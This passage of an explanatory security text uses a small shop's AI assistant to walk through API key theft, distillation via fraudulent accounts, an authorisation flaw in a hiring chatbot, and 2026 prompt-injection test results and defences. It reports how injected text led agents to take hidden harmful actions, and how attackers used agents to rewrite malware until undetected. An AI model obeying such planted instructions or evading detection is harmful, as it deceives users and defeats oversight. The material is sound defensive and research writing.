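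Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They argue that an agent able to do anything is unlikely to be reliably secure with current language models, and that many products need to do only a few kinds of task. The shop's assistant has to look up orders, explain the returns policy and pay refunds. It never needs to follow a stranger's instructions about what to do with a customer's data, so it can still do its job if the shop blocks it from doing so.

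The reply is much weaker for a personal assistant. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user lets outside text decide what the agent does. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 43.3 per cent of cases when the user specified everything, and in 87.5 per cent when the user let a document or web page determine the action. Progent and DRIFT, two systems that restrict an agent's tool calls to fit the user's request, kept the rate to 11 per cent or less for both kinds of task. But on many tasks where outside text determined the action, they allowed only read-only tools, so an agent told to work through a to-do list could read the list but carry out little of it.

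## Stolen keys, mass copying and unguarded back ends, 2023 to 2026

Designs such as CaMeL limit what a fooled model can do, but they don't protect the shop from someone who copies its API key and calls the hosted model directly. API misuse takes four forms:

- Use on someone else's account: a thief runs jobs with a stolen key and the owner pays.
- Use that breaks the terms: an account holder does something that the provider forbids, such as training a rival model or breaking into computers.
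- Use that exhausts money or capacity: someone sends so many requests, or such long ones, that the bill soars or honest users can't get through.
- Access to data that the interface should have refused: a caller asks the software behind a product for another person's records and gets them.

These kinds of misuse often occur together. Someone who steals a key usually runs up a large bill too, and some companies accused of copying models relied partly on stolen keys.

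### Stolen access and its resale

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described a theft observed by the cloud security company Sysdig. The attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in its website software and found credentials for the victim's cloud account, which they tried to use to run Anthropic's Claude models. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services without running a real prompt. It also checked whether an account logged prompts and answers, because the attackers wanted to hide their activity.

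They probably meant to sell the access. Sysdig found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from paying customers and forwards them with one of the stolen credentials, which the customers never see. Brucato worked out the most this could cost the victim in a day. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and the cloud service allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions:

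500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

This figure is an upper limit, and nobody was billed that much. A thief who reaches it also uses up the owner's quota, so the owner's product stops working. Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported a tenfold rise in such requests in July 2024. Most of the prompts were for role-play, according to CyberInsider, and some of the users were in countries such as Russia, where the big technology companies restrict access.

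In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people in a group that resold access to its AI services. It had discovered in late July that people were using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it found that the group had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft called the group Storm-2139 and said that it had altered the AI services, resold access and given buyers instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A court order let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. Some members then blamed one another, and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, The Record reported. The lawsuit exposed the network, but it came about five months after the discovery, while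 a customer who notices a stolen key can cancel it in minutes.

By 2026 thieves were collecting keys on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys programmers had left inside. Others search public code, websites and chatbots. Stolen keys give attackers free computing and also help hide their activity. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners.

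Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal keys. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed, and the system revealed its keys for several model providers. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded in accessing it. The first company could have limited its loss by keeping its production keys out of the environment where the testing system ran.

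Some thieves pose as discount sellers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Claude logins. A shop that buys from such a seller could lose its key and expose its customers' conversations.

The shop's first precaution is to keep its key on its own server, out of the website code and any phone app. If a programmer publishes the key by mistake, the shop has to cancel it and issue a new one, because deleting it from the current code usually leaves it available in older versions.

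### One day's bill for the shop

Suppose the shop pays $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Quartz (2026) gives as the launch price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The shop's assistant makes 1,000 requests a day, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Each request costs 3 cents for input and 1.5 cents for output, so the shop normally pays $45 a day.

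A thief with the key sends five requests a second, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each costs 7 cents, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

5 × 86,400 × $0.07 = $30,240.

| Limit on the key | Highest bill for the day | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,285, including the shop's own $45 | It keeps working |
| 20 requests a minute | $2,016 | Customers compete with the thief for the 20 requests |
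| $100 a day | $100 | It can stop less than five minutes after the theft begins |

The spending cap saves the shop about $30,000 but takes the assistant offline for the rest of the day, unless staff replace the key. That is worthwhile for a shop whose employees can answer emails themselves. A hospital might prefer a higher cap and an alarm that wakes someone. The shop should also have an alarm, set at perhaps $60, because with only a cap, staff would not learn of the theft until the assistant stopped working.

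A visitor can run up the bill without a key, through the chat window, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each new message. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a conversation of *n* turns uses

500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. Ten turns use 27,500 tokens and cost about 28 cents. A hundred turns use 2,525,000 tokens and cost about $25, unless the provider gives a discount for repeated text. A program that opens many long conversations could therefore cost the shop a lot, and a new key wouldn't stop it. Limits on the length of a conversation and on the number of messages per visitor would.

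### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a normal way to make a smaller and cheaper version of one's own model, but providers such as Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build a competing model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported further campaigns by seven companies.

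| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
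| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. This figure overlaps with an earlier one, so the two can't be added.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. The companies mostly wanted examples of Claude writing code, using tools and reasoning step by step. Many of their prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full.

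The 16 million exchanges in the February report average fewer than 700 per account, a number a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use. Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts. Some accounts traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In Moonshot's campaign, technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

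In the September report, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some of the forwarded text contained passwords and internal company documents. If the shop had built its assistant on one of those companies' models, its customers' addresses might have reached Anthropic without the shop knowing.

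Anthropic now bans groups of linked accounts together and blocks requests that its classifiers identify as copying. Claude also gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. Honest developers also lose access to the full reasoning, which might help them find out why an answer went wrong.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) mentions February reports by Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. OpenAI also sent a memo on the subject to a US House committee that month, according to written testimony by Mahmood. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six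 Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to MeriTalk.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime three months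 later. Critics have also pointed out that Anthropic faced accusations of taking authors' books to train Claude (Lichtenberg, 2026). The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Outsiders can't check its account records. The agencies' advisory makes the general accusation more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' evidence. It is much less clear how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.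 This suggests the copying was useful, but not that the companies' models depend on it.

The law has given American companies limited help so far. Export controls cover chips and some software, but Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Uren doubts that the United States can stop the practice.

### Hacking with an attacker's own account

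In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from spies to lone individuals, work the same way.

One of its cases concerns a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude to research targets, write deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also set up agents that checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions.

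A company can notice a stolen key from unexpected charges on its bill, but there is no such warning when attackers pay for their own accounts. The provider has to judge their requests instead, and many of these look like ordinary security work, because people hired to test a company's defences look for the same weak points in its servers as attackers do.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found in these cases. All the hacking operations in its September report used its weaker model families, which it attributes to the safeguards on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may be the reason, but a provider can report only the misuse it detects, and skilled attackers on a better-guarded model might also be better at hiding.

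### Identity checks and vetted access

A provider that can't tell from a request whether its purpose is harmful can check who sent it. Anthropic may require users to prove their identity if their account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened its checks on student, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

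Some developers also limit dangerous abilities to vetted users. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It made Fable 5 public with safeguards that block some work in cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is also limited to approved organisations, according to TechSpot. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

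The case for these programmes is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Without vetting, a provider has to refuse both groups or help both. Identity checks also make mass copying harder, because a company that needs 20,000 accounts has to get 20,000 identities past them.

But criminals already get past identity checks in bulk. The criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies had a system that automatically opened accounts on other services and defeated their identity checks. The system also used copies of verification pages. A victim completed a real check on what looked like the proper website, and the criminal captured the verified session. Identity checks also don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed them. Criminals have also begun to target companies with privileged access, such as outside evaluators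 of new models.

The checks reduce honest users' privacy and delay their work. A researcher without an employer may find it hard to get approval, even for useful work. Users outside the programme are also subject to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that these "sometimes catch harmless requests" and said they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. A customer with 1,000 sessions a day could still face dozens of interruptions daily.

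Vetting customers seems justified for the few abilities that could do great harm. Requiring it for ordinary use makes less sense, because spending limits and traffic monitoring cause honest customers less trouble.

### The hiring chatbot of 2025

McDonald's restaurants screened job applicants through the McHire website, using a chatbot named Olivia made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system behind it with the password "123456". The password belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025).

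The second flaw was more serious: any logged-in caller could retrieve any application by its number. By changing the number, the researchers could open strangers' applications. About 64 million were exposed this way, though that does not mean anyone stole them. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers, but Krebs on Security (2025) found evidence of recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

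A better password would have kept Carroll and Curry out but left the second flaw open to anyone with a valid login. Three checks have to succeed before a system hands over a record:

1. Authentication establishes who the caller is.
2. Function-level authorisation establishes whether this caller may use the operation at all, for example "look up an order".
3. Object-level authorisation establishes whether this caller may use it on this particular record.

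McHire lacked the third. The shop could easily make the same mistake. The parameterised query shown earlier finds an order by its number alone. It is safe from SQL injection, but it gives any logged-in customer any order. The repair is a second condition:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ? AND customer = ?`

As with the restricted order tool, the customer's identity comes from the login, not from the visitor or the model. If the order belongs to someone else, the database returns nothing.

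Without that condition, a program that tries ten order numbers a second can go through 864,000 a day, and 64 million records would take it about 74 days. Long random order numbers would make guessing impractical, but they appear in emails and on parcels, so a stranger who saw one could still use it.

The third check has to be in the code that fetches the record, because every request passes through that code, whether it comes from a model, a browser or an attacker's program. If a developer instead relies on a system prompt that tells the model to discuss only the customer's own orders, an injection could override that instruction. More importantly, an attacker may bypass the model entirely. Carroll and Curry requested the records directly from the system behind Olivia, so they would have obtained them even if the model never disclosed a stranger's application in conversation.

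### Which control stops which misuse

| Control | Stolen key | Use that breaks the terms | Runaway bill | Other people's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key kept on the server and replaced after a leak | Prevents most thefts and ends the rest | No effect | Helps only if a thief caused it | No effect |
| Spending cap with an alarm | Limits the loss | Little effect, because copiers spread their requests over many accounts | Limits the cost, but may stop the service | No effect |
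| Message limits for each visitor | No effect, because the thief bypasses the website | Little effect | Stops one visitor, but not a large group | Slows a search through order numbers |
| Object-level authorisation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Identity checks by the provider | No effect | Make it more expensive | Deter some abusers | No effect |
| Detection of linked accounts and odd traffic | May reveal it after it starts | The best control available, but attackers adapt | May give an early warning | May reveal a search through order numbers |

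The shop can put the first four in place before launch. Object-level authorisation should come first, because the shop can cancel a key or dispute a bill but can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has it.

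## How well products resisted injection in the tests of 2026

Unlike a shop's spending cap, which works the same way every time and needs testing only once, resistance to prompt injection can only be expressed as a percentage. In 2026, published attack success rates ranged from zero to more than 90 per cent, sometimes for the same model, depending largely on how the testers attacked and what they counted.

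### Reading a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. In one test, an automated attacker targeted another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, making 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts, but at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 67.5 per cent. The per-attempt rate helps to estimate how often a single planted text works, and the per-scenario rate shows what a persistent attacker can achieve.

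Scores also depend on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, and on whether the testers attacked the bare model or a whole product with filters and checks on tool calls. The shop calls a hosted model through an API, so it can't count on safeguards the model's maker built into its own apps.

### Why the formula for repeated attempts overshoots

The formula for *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, usually overestimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds when *p* is a published average, because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others.

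Suppose that a test has 100 scenarios. In five of them each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and in the other 95 no attempt ever succeeds. The average is 3 per cent, so for 15 attempts the formula gives

1 − 0.97^15 ≈ 37 per cent.

In fact the attacker breaks the five weak scenarios almost every time and never breaks the rest, so the correct answer is 5 per cent. With *N* scenarios and a separate probability *p*ᵢ for each, the expected share that an attacker breaks is

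(1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

For more than one attempt, this is always lower than the formula's result for the average *p*, unless all the scenarios are equally weak.

Published results show the same gap. The table includes results from the coding test above. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and those for an older Claude model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

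| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (coding) | 2.68% | 200 | over 99% | 67.5% |

This is only partly reassuring, because the shop's assistant may resemble one of the five weak scenarios. If it does, an attacker needs one or two attempts, and the shop can't tell that from the 3 per cent average.

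### A competition with 464 attackers

The largest set of human attacks comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

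In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to use a planted marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked the tool calls, and a language model judged whether the final reply revealed the attack.

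The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate on every model, so participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

Attacks that beat strong models also tended to work on weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, where 44 to 81 per cent worked, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 versions of a text that presented the conversation as a simulation, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

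Unlike an outside attacker, the participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. They also chose their own targets and differed greatly in skill, so the rates are better for ranking models than for predicting how often real attacks succeed.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. The version in the Fable 5.1 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked directly, since attacks written for a model make it look worse than other models.

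| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other models | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Fable 5.1's result is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. It was most vulnerable when operating a computer screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding and zero for ordinary tool use. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other companies' public services may have had such protections switched on. Any such difference would have favoured the competitors.

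Scores from this benchmark are comparable only within the same version. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0 per cent at 15 attempts on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September its score was 4.8 per cent, but Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the tests now included cases in which an older model answered in place of Opus 5.

Other developers have since caught up on attacks of this kind. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, found that attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models.

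Models' resistance to persistent attackers is harder to compare, because developers publish different kinds of figures. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent by continuing its attacks over several turns, and OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The Opus 5 system card of July 2026 reported tests of prompt injection against agents that use a web browser. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts on the previous model, Opus 4.8, and in 3.70 per cent on Opus 5. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attempt on Opus 5 succeeded.

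Auto mode has two layers. Probes inspect the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier examines the model's own tool calls and blocks those that could be dangerous.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal". *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a ClawSouls blog post, quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that layered defences bring the attacks' success rate down to "~0".

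Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that the success rate is low, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If attackers could break 2.3 per cent of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The attacks may also have been less well suited to the newest models. In the September version of the test, professional testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them on later models. Opus 5 with auto mode again had no failures, in 110 scenarios, but nobody had tuned the attacks to get past auto mode.

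### A stronger attacker in September

The Fable 5.1 system card, published less than six weeks after the one for Opus 5, included a much worse result for Opus 5. The result came from a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan had trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks. The old and new versions each made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

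| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | New Shade, no probes | New Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent on the same scenarios because the attacker, Shade, had improved. The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about one-fifth of those against Sonnet 5. Even with the probes on, the new version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario.

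These rates overstate what an attacker unfamiliar with the target could do. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test, with the same tasks and goals, though against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and points out that real attackers don't know their target's set-up and that they risk detection with each attempt. However, an attacker can practise on their own copy of a widely used coding agent.

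The July and September results are compatible, because the two tests covered different kinds of work and the coding test left out auto mode's second layer. If that layer missed one harmful tool call in twenty, independently of the probes, the rate for Opus 5 would fall from 18.21 to about 0.9 per cent. But the probes and the second layer may miss some of the same attacks, because an injection that reads like a normal step in the job is more likely to get past the probes, and the tool call it produces may look normal too.

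### When an older model answers

Some of the Claude figures partly reflect answers from an older model. Anthropic's newest models have classifiers that look for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. When a request triggers a classifier, an older model may answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. For cybersecurity, the older model is Opus 4.8, which resists injection less well than the newest models.

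In the test with the new Shade, about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 56.87 per cent success rate in the table therefore implies that nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 worked.

This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the texts that triggered the classifier may have been the more dangerous ones. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also had fallbacks in this test, but some attacks succeeded against those models directly.

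In July, the earlier Shade succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5, compared with 2.68 per cent in September. Fallbacks probably explain most of the increase. The September test included them for the first time, and Opus 4.8 provided 57 per cent of the valid answers.

A user who chooses a model for its resistance to injection may therefore be switched to a less resistant one partway through a task by a safeguard with a different purpose. The effect varies with the type of work. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored about the same with and without a fallback. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

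### Defences that a developer can add

The *AutoDojo* tests by Ma and colleagues show that fixed attacks can be a misleading measure of add-on defences. Their program starts with known injections and ranks them by how many different user requests they work on. A language model then suggests why some attempts failed and writes a new injection, which the program tests and adds to the ranking. Six rounds against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini were enough to produce the results below. The program had no information about which defence was in place.

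| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on tool calls) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document or web page. In those cases AutoDojo succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent when the user specified everything. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a page says, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss it.

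The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so any product tested on that model would have had an excellent score. With the PIGuard and Protect AI filters, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks on every model, because the filters also removed text that the agents needed.

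ROPE, a newer system that tracks where data came from, as CaMeL does, also resisted injection well, because rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the policies are correct. It lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, much less than CaMeL usually did.

### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers often use an automated attacker to find injections that work, then train the model to resist them. A more successful attacker should provide more training material and so make the model more resistant. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small open models.

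PISmith found more successful injections on both models, for example, 7,132 against 4,282 on Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained each model on each collection in two ways, once by having it imitate good answers and once by rewarding it for good results. They then ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 test cases. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
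|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. With 40 cases, though, each case is 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences are only one or two cases, and only the first, 11 cases against 19, is large. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually gives a worse one.

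He and colleagues think the attackers kept rewording a few tricks that worked. A model trained on thousands of versions of the claim that the user's task is already finished learns to resist that claim and little else. Both attackers had some incentive to vary their texts, but rewording them or adding irrelevant sentences was enough.

PIPETTE, the researchers' alternative, rewards variety in the tricks themselves. A language model describes how each successful injection misleads the agent, and software condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. A new injection then earns a bonus of

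*s* · (1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the dictionary already explains it. A reworded old trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost nothing. After training on these more varied attacks, with a method that also corrects individual steps in the agent's answers, three models had attack success rates of 0 to 10 per cent against adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. They completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. He and colleagues have not shown that the method works as well on the much larger models that companies sell.

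### Better models make better attackers

Kurakin and colleagues had up to 16 agents work together on each injection. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and could query the target up to 320 times in total. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to get the target to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. The harmless goals were meant to test whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises a dangerous action.

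Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of the seven models. Attacks by another copy of Argon succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. Attacks on three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 99. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash did not succeed against Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. As with Shade, a defender's score can drop sharply when a better attacker appears, and each new model can be used for attack as well as defence.

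An agent may be more willing to take a harmless action than a harmful one. The Gemini models in these tests also had none of the protections Google normally adds. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

### Can injection be solved, or only made rare?

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view that month. The 2026 tests support this view for the models themselves. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that injection is "quite far from solved" and advise against relying on training alone.

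Cherny's claim, by contrast, is about how often attacks succeed against a product with several layers of defence. The July and September browser tests support this claim for the attacks that Anthropic tried. A product can be safe enough to use even if it can be broken, just as a bank accepts some card fraud.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which attackers to expect and how much harm one success does. If an attacker sends the same injection to 1,000 inboxes, a success rate of 0.1 per cent gives one victim on average, while 18.21 per cent gives 182. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter when agents read thousands of outside texts a day. Attackers can also look for the scenarios where defences are weak and concentrate on those, so an average rate is a poor guide to the damage.

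A shop can absorb an occasional false refund, but one successful injection in a thousand could be too many for an assistant that can forward a company's whole mailbox. No test in 2026 was large or hard enough to rule out that success rate.

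## Mapping one product's threats before launch

Published attack success rates describe other companies' tools and data, so they can't show the shop where its own assistant is weak. The shop's team can work that out from the design before launch. Adam Shostack, who helped develop Microsoft's method for this work, divides it into four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains:

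1. "What are we working on?" The team draws the product and lists what is worth protecting.
2. "What can go wrong?" It looks for attacks on each part of the drawing.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" It chooses a control for each threat, or accepts the risk.
4. "Did we do a good job?" It tests the controls and looks for gaps in the map.

In *What is threat modeling?*, the Threat Modeling Manifesto changes the last question to whether the team did a "good enough" job. This better suits a small company, which can't remove every threat and has to decide when to stop.

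### Diagrams and the six STRIDE categories

Teams usually draw a data flow diagram. It shows outside parties (people and systems the team doesn't control), programs, and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries.

Many teams find threats by checking each part of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of attack. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*, for use while a product is still being designed. STRIDE is much older than language models, but all six categories apply to the shop's assistant.

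| Category | General meaning | Example in the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A chat message imitates a notice from the shop's management |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | A planted review adds instructions to the model's prompt |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the log doesn't show what led to it |
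| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone who may not see it | The model reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Keeping legitimate users out | A program holds endless conversations until the day's budget is gone |
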